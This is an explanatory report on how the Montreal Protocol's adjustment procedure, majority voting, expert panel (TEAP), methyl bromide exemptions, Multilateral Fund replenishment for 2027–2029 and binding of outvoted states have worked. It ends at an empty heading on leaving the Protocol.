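### A small loosening in 2018

In Quito in 2018, the parties widened the list of permitted HCFC uses, which loosened controls only slightly. The allowance and the phase-out dates did not change, so a country could spread the same small quantity over more uses without consuming more in total. The adjustment also allowed the parties to grant essential-use exemptions, which could add to the total.

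The change also came at the end of a phase-out. No adjustment has reversed a major cut, although the same majority can shorten or lengthen a timetable.

### Has anyone ever called a vote?

The parties have apparently never used the majority vote. In July 2026 they had to fill seats on the Implementation Committee, which examines possible breaches of the Protocol. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Megumi Seki, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, hoped for consensus and noted that a vote would be the Protocol's first. If the parties had never voted by then, they must have adopted all seven adjustments by consensus. Seki's passing remark is weaker evidence than the minutes of every meeting, but the Secretariat services those meetings.

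It is harder to say whether the vote mattered despite never being used. A government that expects to lose a vote on an adjustment has little to gain from holding out, since the new limit will bind it anyway. It does better to trade its agreement for a later deadline, an exemption or money. On this view, the last-resort vote weakens every objector's bargaining position even if nobody mentions it.

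The parties' arguments over voting rules support this explanation. They would have had little reason to negotiate the double majority in 1990 if nobody expected the rule to matter. The four governments that wanted a consensus rule for global warming potentials in 2016 evidently thought a majority might outvote them. Still, a government can easily guard against a vote it thinks unlikely, so their proposals do not show that any past adjustment depended on the threat of a vote.

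It is also possible that the option of a majority vote made no difference. Each adjustment contained something for the parties most likely to object. The CFC phase-out came with exemptions and extra production for developing countries, the Vienna adjustments kept the ten-year delay tied to the slower 1990 timetable, and the 2007 acceleration came with funding. If these concessions left every government better off than it would have been with no agreement, they are enough to explain the consensus. A large producer that lost a vote could also withdraw or fail to comply, and the other parties had good reason to avoid that. After more than thirty years without a vote, governments may no longer take the threat of one seriously.

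The dispute over the committee seats fits both explanations. The group of Eastern European states could not agree on a candidate in November 2025, and the parties postponed the decision instead of voting. They held a special meeting in July 2026 to settle it, which started almost an hour late while delegates kept talking. Armenia then announced that the group had agreed on Azerbaijan, and Uzbekistan, which had offered another candidate, gave its support "in the interest of consensus". The prospect of a vote may have produced the agreement, but so may an ordinary deadline. The dispute also concerned only one committee seat and did not threaten any country's industry.

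Internal papers from governments that were reluctant to accept an adjustment would be better evidence. They might show whether officials counted likely votes and advised ministers to give way because they would lose. Without such papers, researchers could compare each government's opening position with the final text. If the most reluctant party still preferred the adjustment to the existing limits, it did not need the threat of a vote to accept it. If the adjustment left that party worse off than the existing limits, and it received nothing elsewhere in return, fear of being outvoted becomes a more plausible reason for accepting. The 2007 negotiations would be a good case for this test because the proposals differed and the costs fell heavily on a few large producers.

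Adjustments made before and after 1992 can also be compared, because the consumption test ended that year and the largest consumers lost their power to block. If governments bargained with the vote in mind, later adjustments should have moved towards what smaller consumers wanted. The Vienna adjustments, which spared Article 5 parties the tighter 1992 timetable, are consistent with this. But there are only seven adjustments, and the Multilateral Fund began work at about the same time, so it would be hard to separate its effect from that of the voting change.

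The record therefore shows that states can accept a rule that allows a majority to bind them. No party has yet had to choose between complying with an adjustment it voted against and leaving the Protocol, so it is not known what happens when a majority uses the rule.

### What the revisions did for ozone and the climate

The 1987 limits alone would not have repaired the ozone layer. The World Meteorological Organization's 2006 booklet of questions and answers compared projected levels of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere under successive versions of the treaty. With no Protocol, the level would have reached about ten times its 1980 value by the mid-2050s. The original limits would only have delayed the rise, by a decade or more. Projections first showed a long-term fall with the changes agreed in Copenhagen in 1992.

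This comparison measures the value of revising the treaty, but it combines the effects of the adjustments and the amendment from each meeting. Looking at the chemicals separately partly distinguishes them. The main CFCs and the halons were in the treaty from the start, so every tightening of their limits came through adjustments. Amendments brought carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform, HCFCs and methyl bromide under control, and adjustments could only speed up their phase-out afterwards.

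The effects of adjustments and amendments cannot be fully separated. The London Amendment wrote the Multilateral Fund into the treaty, and the fund helped Article 5 parties meet CFC limits that adjustments had set. If a developing country closed a CFC factory on time because the fund paid for new equipment, both the adjustment and the amendment contributed.

The best-known estimates of the Protocol's benefits do not isolate the effect of its revisions either. They compare a world with the Protocol to one without it, and some of the benefits would have come from the 1987 limits alone. The Ozone Secretariat cites a 2012 article estimating that the Protocol would prevent up to 2 million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030, and a 2009 article estimating that it had averted more than 135 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

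Recovery is also slow. UNEP said in a 2024 speech that ozone would return to 1980 levels by mid-century worldwide and by about 2066 over Antarctica (EIN Presswire, *Protecting the ozone layer for people, nature and climate stability*). Both dates depend on countries continuing to comply.

Part of the Protocol's climate benefit can be attributed to amendment alone. According to IISD, the research institute that publishes the Bulletin, the Protocol's original measures could avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, and the Kigali Amendment another 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100. The parties could not have achieved the Kigali reduction by adjustment, because HFCs were not on the Protocol's list of controlled substances. The estimate of up to 1°C combines the effects of the 1987 text with those of later adjustments and amendments.

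### HFCs, where adjustment was not available

In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius, which had both pressed for faster HCFC cuts in 2007, proposed bringing HFCs under the Protocol, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). The parties took several years to agree even on how to negotiate. They settled on a path towards an amendment in Dubai in 2015 and adopted the text in Kigali on 15 October 2016. The amendment entered into force in January 2019, about ten years after the first proposal.

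The need for an amendment explains only part of that time. The parties spent about seven years reaching agreement and a little over two years waiting for the amendment to take effect. If an adjustment had been possible and had taken the average 250 days to take effect, the limits would have been in force about 18 months earlier. An adjustment might also have shortened the negotiations by giving objectors less power, but that depends on whether the threat of a vote works. The parties could also have adopted the Kigali Amendment by a two-thirds vote, but they did not do so in seven years of talks. That vote would have been less useful to them than a vote on an adjustment, since a state that lost it could have refused to ratify.

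The larger drawback of the amendment route is that it leaves some states out. Ratifications passed 100 in 2020 and reached 173 by July 2026. In November 2026, allAfrica reported that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified. The other 22 included Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. UNEP had hoped for universal ratification by the amendment's tenth anniversary in October, but by July many delegates privately doubted this was possible.

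These gaps also cause practical problems for the states that have joined. The experts who estimated the Multilateral Fund's needs for 2027–2029 assumed that 19 Article 5 parties would ratify, but conceded that this was optimistic when Japan questioned it. Azerbaijan, bound by the amendment only since 2026, told the July meeting that it still had to establish a baseline and set up its regulations. It asked the parties to clarify how the HFC limits applied to it, because other countries had begun their cuts years earlier.

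The parties can now tighten the HFC timetable by adjustment. India, for example, must freeze its HFC production and consumption in 2028, make its first 10% cut in 2032 and reach an 85% reduction in 2047. A future meeting could move all three dates, but the change would probably not affect states that have not ratified the Kigali Amendment.

### Nitrous oxide in 2026

Nitrous oxide breaks down in the stratosphere into compounds that destroy ozone. It comes mainly from fertilised soils and also from some industrial processes. The Protocol does not list it, so adding it would require another amendment. At the July 2026 meeting in Bangkok, Lesotho called nitrous oxide the last ozone-depleting substance outside the Protocol's control. Lesotho asked the scientific and technical panels for an assessment but did not ask for limits.

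On the Thursday of that week Lesotho briefly presented its proposal, then withdrew it because, it said, the African Group needed to discuss it further. The debate that followed shows how much opposition even an assessment would face. Bahrain, supported by Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Turkmenistan, Lebanon, Syria and Kuwait, argued that countries were already committing heavy resources to existing controls, that many developing economies depended on agriculture and that other treaties were better suited to the problem. Russia denied any connection between nitrous oxide and atmospheric ozone, contradicting established chemistry. Switzerland, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Africa welcomed further discussion, and Switzerland pointed out that the industrial uses could fall within the Protocol's scope.

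The meeting closed the item, although Lesotho hoped to bring it back. At the Meeting of the Parties in Kigali that November, the Centre for Environment Justice and Development and 13 other organisations it spoke for called for action on nitrous oxide and other "emerging threats", KBC reported in *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*.

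## What does the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel do, and do parties follow its advice?

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises the parties on which substitutes for controlled substances exist, what they cost, which exemptions seem justified and how much money Article 5 parties need in order to comply. The parties make the decisions, although Article 2(9) requires them to base any adjustment on the regular assessments. On CFCs they went slightly further than the experts had thought feasible. On methyl bromide they generally worked from the experts' figures but bargained over the totals. For 2027–2029 they agreed on little more than half of the panel's lowest funding estimate.

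### The panels and their committees

The parties created TEAP in 1990 by merging the technology and economics panels that had worked on the first assessment. It works alongside the Scientific Assessment Panel, which studies the ozone layer and the gases that damage it, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, which studies how ultraviolet radiation affects people, plants and materials.

TEAP and the Scientific Assessment Panel use different methods to estimate emissions of HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product when they make HCFC-22. TEAP builds up its estimate from industry data, while the Scientific Assessment Panel works backwards from concentrations in the air. The two results should roughly agree, but in November 2025 they were still between 9,600 and 13,300 tonnes apart, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties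 to the Montreal Protocol* (2025), and TEAP had found no new source that could explain the difference.

TEAP's five technical options committees do most of its detailed work. They cover fire suppression; foams; methyl bromide; medical uses and chemicals; and refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps. When they reported to the same meeting, they were preparing their part of the 2026 four-yearly assessment (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). More than 150 volunteers serve on the panel and its committees (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group*, 2026). The refrigeration committee and the medical and chemicals committee have about 40 members each. The panel itself is much smaller and consists mainly of the committees' co-chairs and a few senior experts. It sets up a temporary task force when a question, such as funding, involves several committees.

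### Who the experts are and what they may say

Governments nominate the experts. Under terms of reference that the parties last rewrote in 2012, the Meeting of the Parties appoints panel members for up to four years at a time. The committees' co-chairs choose the other committee members in consultation with the panel. The parties want about half the members to come from Article 5 parties. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government, a company or anyone else.

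Many members work for companies that make or use controlled substances or their substitutes. The rules allow this but require members to disclose interests that could affect their judgement, including who employs them and who pays for their participation. A member with a conflict may have to stand aside from part of the work. The committees write their reports by consensus, but if members still disagree, the report must include the minority view. This lets governments see when the experts were divided, which a majority vote could have hidden.

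The terms of reference also allow TEAP to give technical recommendations when the parties ask for them, but it is not supposed to recommend policies. Its reports therefore often end with options that parties "may wish to consider".

Airlines use halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds, and they depend on old stocks because new production has largely ended. The panel's fire suppression committee modelled 20 scenarios for those stocks, discarded the ones with implausibly high emissions and concluded that supplies would run out between 2031 and 2039, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). Aircraft designs now in production will need halon for at least 50 years. The committee suggested that the parties consider whether their procedure for essential-use exemptions would still work,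 because a single government may not be able to tell how much halon the world's airlines need. It did not propose a new exemption. At a meeting in July 2026, several governments replied that a shortage was not imminent and the matter was not urgent, and the parties postponed the subject until 2027.

### How fast could industry replace CFCs?

In 1989, before TEAP existed in its present form, the technology panel reported that it was technically feasible to cut production and consumption of the five main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. In the London adjustments of 1990, the parties went slightly further and set a limit of zero for 2000. In late 1991 TEAP reported that industrialised countries could eliminate almost all consumption between 1995 and 1997, and the following year the parties chose 1996.

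| | What the experts thought feasible | What the parties decided |
|---|---|---|
| First round | A cut of at least 95% by 2000 (1989) | Zero in 2000 (London, 1990) |
| Second round | Almost complete phase-out by 1995–1997 (1991) | Zero in 1996 (Copenhagen, 1992) |

The dates match closely, but the parties may not have chosen them because of the experts' advice. In May 1989, before the panel had finished its first report, governments meeting in Helsinki declared that they would phase out CFCs by 2000 at the latest. The European Community had set itself the same aim in March. The panel probably did more to reassure governments that their target was achievable than to suggest it. That reassurance still mattered, because when an industry claimed that no substitute existed, a minister who wanted a ban could point to a report that people from the same industry had helped to write.

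Most industrialised countries met the 1996 deadline. Russia was the main exception and did not stop making CFCs until the end of 2000, because its economy was collapsing. Companies in other non-Article 5 parties continued to use small amounts in asthma inhalers, under essential-use exemptions, for more than a decade after the ban, because medicines were slow to test and approve. The experts had therefore judged the technology fairly well.

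The outcome is only a partial test of the forecast, however, because the forecast was partly self-fulfilling. Once the parties had adopted a deadline, companies had a reason to develop substitutes in time to meet it. If the panel had reported in 1989 that only a 60% cut was feasible and the parties had accepted this, manufacturers would have invested less and the lower figure might have looked equally accurate.

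Some users of CFCs also moved faster than the deadlines required. Electronics companies used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. The Canadian telephone-equipment maker Northern Telecom had removed it from its factories by early 1992, partly by changing its soldering process so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. The panel's solvents committee included engineers who ran production lines. They could see that a factory might not need a replacement solvent, whereas someone who knew only the chemicals market would have looked for one.

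### Exemptions for methyl bromide

The experts advised on a limit for everyone in the case of CFCs, but for methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, they had to judge requests from individual governments, often on behalf of growers who expected to lose money. Non-Article 5 parties had to stop using methyl bromide in 2005, except for quarantine and for uses that the parties agreed were "critical". Under a 1997 decision, a use is critical only if losing methyl bromide would cause significant market disruption and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

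The review follows a yearly cycle:

1. Growers or food processors apply to their own government, which decides which requests to support.
2. The government sends the Ozone Secretariat a nomination for each use, such as strawberries in open fields, with the tonnage and the evidence on alternatives.
3. The methyl bromide committee examines the nomination and can put questions to the government. It then recommends all of the tonnage, part of it or none, or reports that it cannot assess the request.
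4. The Meeting of the Parties decides how much to allow.

The committee often recommended less than a government requested because growers elsewhere managed with lower doses, or because plastic sheeting over the soil would keep the gas in longer. These are technical judgements, but they determine who bears a cost. An alternative that works on a trial plot may still cut a farmer's yield by a tenth, and the 1997 decision does not specify how large a loss makes an alternative economically unfeasible.

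The United States made the largest request. It had used about 25,500 tonnes in 1991, its baseline year, and originally asked for about 9,900 tonnes (39% of the baseline) for 2005. The parties could not agree on the exemptions at their regular meeting in 2003 and held an extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004. There they approved critical uses of 8,942 tonnes (35%) but allowed the United States to produce or import only 7,659 tonnes (30%). Growers had to obtain the other 1,283 tonnes from existing stocks.

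| United States, 2005 | Tonnes | Share of 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | about 9,900 | 39% |
| Critical uses the parties approved in March 2004 | 8,942 | 35% |
| New production and imports the parties allowed | 7,659 | 30% |

The approved 8,942 tonnes is a total for particular crops and buildings, the kind of need that the committee assesses. The lower approved ceiling on new supply was a political compromise between the United States and governments, especially in Europe, that objected to letting American farmers use more in 2005 than the 30% limit of the two previous years had allowed. The parties used the stocks to reconcile the two positions. A dispute about the legal force of these exemptions later reached a United States court.

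In most years the parties based their decisions on the committee's figures, but governments with large requests contested its cuts. The parties responded in 2004 with more detailed working procedures, including standard assumptions that the committee had to explain and opportunities for the nominating government to reply. These procedures made the review more predictable and also gave applicants more chances to argue for a higher figure.

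Total exemptions fell from roughly 16,000 tonnes in 2005 to less than 200 tonnes in 2019, and the United States received its last one for 2016. The yearly review therefore gave some growers twelve more years but did not become a permanent loophole. Quarantine and pre-shipment uses need no exemption, so they never go through this review.

### Funding for 2027–2029, from request to decision

Every three years the parties decide how much money to put into the Multilateral Fund, and they ask TEAP beforehand how much Article 5 parties will need. The latest round took a year from request to decision.

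| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The parties adopt terms of reference for the study |
| December 2025 | A TEAP expert meets members of the Fund's Executive Committee |
| February 2026 | The task force meets in Montreal and consults the Fund's staff |
| April 2026 | TEAP reviews the draft in Brussels |
| May 2026 | The task force publishes its estimate |
| July 2026 | The parties question the experts and agree on a list of further analysis |
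| November 2026 | The parties consider a revised estimate and agree on the amount |

The parties set much of the method in advance. They told TEAP to calculate what compliance would cost, independently of the Fund's business plan, and to use past project costs as well as the maximum prices in the Fund's guidelines. They even negotiated over whether the study should cover digital tools for refrigerator technicians, which some delegations wanted and others thought premature. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they settled on asking TEAP to "take into account" such tools. The task force wrote a chapter on them but left them out of its totals.

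The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) lists eighteen task force members. Twelve came from Article 5 parties, which would receive the money, and six from non-Article 5 parties, which would provide it. Fifteen already served on the panel or its committees, and three were independent consultants.

In May the task force estimated that the Fund would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth Meeting* (2026) breaks the estimate down as follows:

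| 2027–2029, millions of dollars | Low-end range | High-end range |
|---|---|---|
| Phasing out HCFCs | 451 | 573 |
| Phasing down HFCs | 702–781 | 970–1,053 |
| Staff, national ozone offices and other standing costs | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 1,282–1,361 | 1,672–1,755 |

The $122 million difference for HCFCs comes from the price per kilogram. The low figure uses the average cost of past manufacturing projects, and the high figure uses the most the Fund's guidelines allow. For HFCs, the range also depends on whether the task force allowed for the higher costs of small and medium-sized firms, and on how much of the money the Fund would pay early rather than after 2029.

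Other assumptions affected every figure in the table. The task force counted all 144 Article 5 parties as eligible for funding because it expected them all to ratify the Kigali Amendment by 2029. It assigned 90% of the remaining HCFC funding to this three-year period. It also deducted 15% from manufacturers' costs to allow for foreign ownership.

Donors most disliked the experts' assumption about the starting point for HFC cuts. In July the experts explained to the United States that, in line with their terms of reference, they had measured cuts from each country's baseline, not its current consumption. Suppose a country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes must cut 10% by 2029, to 900 tonnes, and now consumes 850. If cuts are measured from the baseline, it needs money to eliminate 100 tonnes, which would cost $1 million at $10 a kilogram. If they are measured from current consumption, it already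 complies and needs nothing, so donors can reasonably object to paying for cuts that nobody has to make. But if the country's demand for cooling grows by 3% a year, it will consume about 902 tonnes after two years and break the limit, so recipients can reasonably object to a method that ignores growth.

Donors also pointed to the Fund's unspent money. Australia and the United States argued that previous funding had far exceeded what Article 5 parties needed, and the United States complained that the task force was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye wanted funding to match the needs that TEAP had identified. The parties then asked the task force to recalculate, using costs and average funding levels from the past six years and alternative assumptions about HFC baselines.

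The recalculation lowered the range by only about 4% at each end, to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, allAfrica reported from the November meeting in Kigali. But the parties agreed on only $695 million, made up of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to allAfrica's later report. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) gives the same total. That is 57% of the low estimate and 41% of the high one.

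### Did the parties reject TEAP's findings?

TEAP estimated the cost of compliance under certain assumptions. The parties decided how much to pay, which also depends on national budgets, what the Fund can spend in three years and what donors expect from recipient countries. A government can accept that converting a factory costs $2 million and still want the owner to pay half, or want the Fund to pay in 2030. The gap between the estimate and the amount agreed therefore does not, by itself, show that the parties rejected TEAP's technical findings.

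Some evidence supported the donors' view that the Fund could not spend so much so quickly. The panel's table of past budgets shows that almost $429 million of the $965 million available for 2024–2026 was left over from earlier periods. The $335 million carried into 2027–2029 equals more than a third of that $965 million. Even the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that wanted strong implementation, asked for less than TEAP's lowest figure. It recommended about the same amount as the previous $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

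Yet carried-over money explains only part of the result. New contributions fell by almost a third, from $525.6 million to $360 million, and were lower than in any of the eleven funding rounds since 1994, even before adjusting for inflation. Errors in the original arithmetic cannot explain a gap of at least $535 million, because the recalculation changed the estimate by only about 4%. The donors seem either to have disagreed with the estimate's basic premises, such as universal ratification and cuts measured from the baseline, or to have been unwilling to pay. Either would lead a government to offer less, so it is impossible to tell which from the agreed sum.

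Countries' compliance over the next few years will provide better evidence. If Article 5 parties meet their HFC limits for 2028 and 2029 with $695 million, either TEAP's estimate was too high or governments and companies found the money elsewhere. If many miss their limits for lack of funds, $695 million was too little. TEAP expects costs of between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion for 2030–2032, and any projects the Fund postpones would add to them.

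In all three cases, the experts had the most influence when the parties asked what was technically possible and the least when they asked who should pay. The methyl bromide exemptions fall between these two kinds of question, because each involved both a technical judgement and a loss for identifiable growers.

### Experts with employers

Critics mainly object that TEAP's experts may favour the products of the companies that pay them. Experts can do this without lying. A chemist whose employer sells a substitute knows its advantages in detail and may underrate a rival product or a method that needs no chemical. Someone whose company still depends on the old substance may see every obstacle to replacing it.

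Defenders reply that governments do not have this knowledge. Few environment ministries employ anyone who has redesigned a compressor or certified an aircraft fire extinguisher. If TEAP excluded everyone with a commercial interest, the parties would have to rely on what companies chose to tell them in lobbying meetings, where no competitor is present to correct false claims. In a committee, a manufacturer's expert has to defend a claim to engineers from rival firms, customers, universities and government agencies. A comparable panel for AI would also have to choose whether to include employees of the companies that build the models.

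Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) supports the defenders. Parson argues that the technology panels were central to the treaty's success because companies gained from taking part. Their engineers learned how others were solving the same problems and brought back solutions they could use, so the committees advanced the substitutes they were assessing. Penelope Canan and Nancy Reichman's *Ozone Connections* (2002), a sociological study of the people on the panel, reaches a similar view and emphasises the personal ties and trust among the experts, many of whom worked together for years.

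Brian Gareau is much more critical in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), which deals mainly with methyl bromide. Gareau argues that the "market disruption" test shifted the question from protecting the ozone layer to keeping growers competitive, especially Californian strawberry growers, and that this slowed the phase-out. The criticism concerns the rule the parties wrote as much as the experts who applied it.

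These findings are compatible because the incentives differed. Many companies on the early CFC committees were users with no particular loyalty to the old chemical. They would have to replace it anyway, so they gained by finding a substitute early. Strawberry growers with an exemption could keep using a product that worked, and only those without one had to change. Industry knowledge is probably most reliable when the experts' employers benefit from solving the problem, and it needs the most checking when they benefit from delay.

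A recent debate about PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals that break down very slowly, shows how hard it is to separate the two. Some governments are preparing to restrict PFAS, and if they define the term broadly, the restrictions could cover several refrigerants and halon substitutes. In July 2026 TEAP told the parties that the popular term "forever chemicals" was misleading for many of these substances and, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, called for better alignment between countries' regulations. It also reported that the aviation industry would not invest in the leading halon substitute until it knew whether the new rules would allow the substitute.

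The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) records that the TEAP representative, Woodcock, when asked about this, replied that the panel's advice was always policy-neutral and that it did not want to interfere in any government's regulation. How regulation affects investment is a legitimate subject for a technical finding. A call for countries to align their rules is closer to a policy recommendation, and manufacturers of fluorinated chemicals would welcome it. This does not show that any member acted for an employer, since an independent chemist could reach the same conclusion.

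Governments that expect to receive money also suspect bias. In November 2025 Kuwait warned against conflicts of interest in the funding task force before TEAP had formed it. The published list of members does little to settle such doubts, because under "affiliation" it mostly gives their positions on TEAP and its committees. Readers have to look for members' employers in the separate disclosures.

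Air samples can reveal HFC-23 emissions that companies or governments do not report. Scientists know that the reported figures are incomplete, but they cannot yet say who is responsible, partly because large regions have no monitoring stations. No similar independent check exists for a claim that a substitute is too expensive or will take ten more years to develop. For those claims, the parties depend on the mix of interests within each committee.

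### Workload and reform in 2025 and 2026

TEAP's volunteers have more work than when the treaty covered only CFCs and halons, because they now also assess HFCs, energy efficiency, the recovery of old refrigerants and the side effects of substitutes. During the July 2026 talks on the funding study, several delegations and the Secretariat opposed one request for further analysis as too broad for an already overstretched task force, and the sponsors withdrew the request.

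Money also affects who can serve. The Secretariat pays travel costs only for experts from Article 5 parties, apart from occasional extra funds. Others need support from their governments or employers. A large chemical company can easily afford to send someone to meetings for several years, but a university or small firm may not. Tight budgets may therefore increase the share of industry experts from richer countries without anyone intending it.

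The parties have discussed reorganising TEAP since 2010. In November 2025 an informal group concluded that the time was not right, and the Meeting of the Parties postponed the question. The proposals in July 2026 were mostly modest:

- TEAP wanted to formalise the two halves of the medical and chemicals committee as subcommittees. The United Kingdom and the European Union preferred to split it into two committees.
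- Helen Tope, the committee's co-chair, argued that full separation would make it harder to discuss subjects that concern both halves, and asked for four co-chairs instead.
- TEAP was considering a permanent task force on funding, because assembling a new one every three years is difficult.
- Australia argued that senior experts should not sit on the panel and one of its committees at the same time.
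- Senegal asked for more members from Africa and other Article 5 parties, with mentoring for new experts. Saudi Arabia wanted to ensure that countries with very hot climates were represented.

When the United States asked how TEAP had consulted its committees about restructuring them, the panel admitted that their answers might have been biased. None of the proposals directly addressed members' employment by industry, although Senegal's call to renew the membership regularly would limit how long any one company's expert could serve. The July meeting agreed only to continue the discussion in November. TEAP warned that some members would probably leave after finishing the 2026 assessment, so it will have to recruit replacements whatever the parties decide about its structure.

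## Is it lawful and legitimate to bind a state that voted no?

An adjustment lawfully binds a party that voted against it, because every party has ratified a treaty that makes adjustments "binding on all Parties". A state must normally accept each change to a treaty before being bound by it, but states can agree on a different procedure. It is harder to say whether the procedure is legitimate, meaning that an outvoted government and its citizens have good reason to accept the result. Legal scholars disagree about how much a state consents to when it accepts a procedure for making future rules. In the United States, a 2006 ruling on another kind of decision by the parties raised constitutional doubts that could extend to adjustments.

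### Consent in advance

The usual defence of the procedure is that a state consents to later adjustments when it ratifies the Protocol. Its government can read Article 2(9) before joining, and its parliament can refuse to ratify because of it. Similarly, a person who buys shares in a company accepts that the other shareholders may outvote them. Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, explains without necessarily endorsing the argument that a state may not foresee each later decision, but must know that the process it is joining will change its obligations.

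Scott's *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* takes a similar view of environmental treaties in general. It argues that their new procedures test the limits of treaty law without departing significantly from the principle of consent, and then asks whether they should depart from it.

Critics reply that consent to a procedure is much weaker than consent to a rule. A state knows roughly what a 50% cut will cost when it accepts one, but it can't know the cost of whatever limit two-thirds of the parties may later choose. The international lawyer Christian Tomuschat called this kind of advance consent "a pure legal fiction", and *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer, 2007) quotes him in support. Helfer counts a rule as nonconsensual if it binds a state that has not affirmatively accepted that rule, even if the state earlier accepted the procedure for making it.

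Helfer's main concern is whether outvoted states will comply. International law has no police force, so a government can break a rule it dislikes even after joining the treaty. It has more reason to do so if other states imposed the rule on it. Majority decisions therefore bring more states under a rule but may reduce the share that obey it. An outvoted state could try to renegotiate, escape the rule or leave the treaty, but Helfer thinks it will most likely just not comply.

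The adjustment procedure takes more power from parliaments than from governments. A legislature that approved the Protocol in 1988 approved a 50% cut in the main CFCs. By the end of 1992, government delegates had turned that cut into a ban from 1996. No government blocked the change, and the treaty did not require any legislature to vote on it. So far, no majority has overruled a state, but every adjustment shifts some power from parliaments to ministers and diplomats, even when all governments agree.

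Daniel Bodansky, in *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (1999), expected legitimacy to become a central issue in environmental law as decisions moved from national to international bodies. His main concern was the perception that the international process is not democratic enough. The American law professor John Yoo, whom Hathaway quotes, complained in 2000 that states were transferring rulemaking to organizations that "lack American openness and accountability".

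Consent matters, but so does harm to other countries. A country that keeps making CFCs thins the ozone layer above other countries, whose citizens have not agreed to the extra ultraviolet radiation. If one government can veto a tighter limit, it decides for those citizens as well. The need for speed also favours majority decisions. Jutta Brunnée argued in a 2002 article, which Helfer quotes, that ordinary treaty-making is "too sluggish" to respond in time to environmental decline. These are good reasons for states to decide about ozone together, but they do not justify giving a majority unlimited power over the treaty's members.

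### How unusual is the procedure?

States began to set up regular rule-making meetings under treaties after the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm, to make environmental treaties more efficient and flexible, as Fitzmaurice (2023) explained in a report for the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers. Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein (2000), in *Autonomous Institutional Arrangements in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, call these bodies "autonomous" because they are distinct from the member states and have their own lawmaking powers. On this view, a state that joins the Protocol joins a standing institution as well as accepting a list of limits.

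Few of these institutions can bind a member that objects. Helfer describes a broad erosion of state consent since the early 1980s, but finds that treaties rarely let a large majority adopt changes that need no ratification and that no state can opt out of. The Montreal Protocol is the most widely cited example. Brunnée finds only a handful of other environmental treaties that allow similarly substantive changes without an opt-out, and those require consensus.

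Guzman and Landsidle argue in *The Myth of International Delegation* (2008) that meaningful delegations of sovereignty are extremely rare and, where they exist, "carefully cabined". In their view, national governments still hold the authority to decide in every area. The Protocol fits this account reasonably well, since its parties can bind an objector only on a short list of technical matters. But adjustments ended an entire line of products, so even a narrow delegation can have large effects.

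Other bodies have wider powers over dissenting states. Some amendments to the International Monetary Fund's rules bind every member once three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, have approved them. In September 2001 the fifteen members of the United Nations Security Council ordered every UN member to stop the financing of terrorism. They took the main duties from a treaty that only four states had ratified. The Protocol's procedure gives outvoted states more say than the Security Council's does, because every party can attend, speak and vote.

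Governments have nonetheless defended the ordinary rule of consent. The UN Secretariat once suggested that certain treaties could enter into force automatically for all states except those that voted against them or opted out. According to Helfer, states objected loudly, even though any unwilling state could have avoided being bound.

### What limits the majority's power?

Adjustments cannot add a chemical or create a new institution, and defenders of the Protocol point to this narrow scope. But Article 2(9) sets no minimum for the limits, so an adjustment can turn a modest cut into a ban. States that joined in the 1980s had fair warning of this, because the preamble, printed in Revised Laws of Saint Lucia's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2023), describes the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as the treaty's "ultimate objective".

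Unlike CFCs, HFCs do not deplete ozone, and the Kigali timetable reduces them without eliminating them. The wording of Article 2(9) apparently allows the parties to eliminate the remaining allowances, such as India's final 15%, by adjustment. A government that ratified a partial reduction would then have a stronger complaint than one that ratified a treaty aimed at eliminating CFCs, because it had less reason to expect a ban.

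The parties must base adjustments on expert assessments, which makes it harder for them to choose a limit merely to damage a competitor's industry, although no independent body enforces this duty. A state that considers a limit unfounded can start a dispute under the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Unless both sides have accepted a court or arbitration, the dispute goes to a conciliation commission, which can only make recommendations. Expert findings also cannot replace a parliament's judgement, because they may show that a ban is feasible without settling who should pay for it.

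The double majority protects each group as a whole, but not a state whose interests differ from those of its group. In 2007 a developing country with large HCFC factories had much more at stake than one that imported small amounts for repairs, yet both would have voted in the same group.

Helfer regards the duty to seek consensus and the double majority as safeguards that reduce the risk of binding a state against its will, but also observes that environmental treaties have used such procedures only where the parties largely agreed that action was needed. It is unknown whether the procedures would work among deeply divided states.

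The case for advance consent is fairly strong when an adjustment speeds up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already aims to eliminate. It is weaker when an adjustment changes that aim, or when nearly all the costs fall on one state that the others can easily outvote.

### Leaving the Protocol

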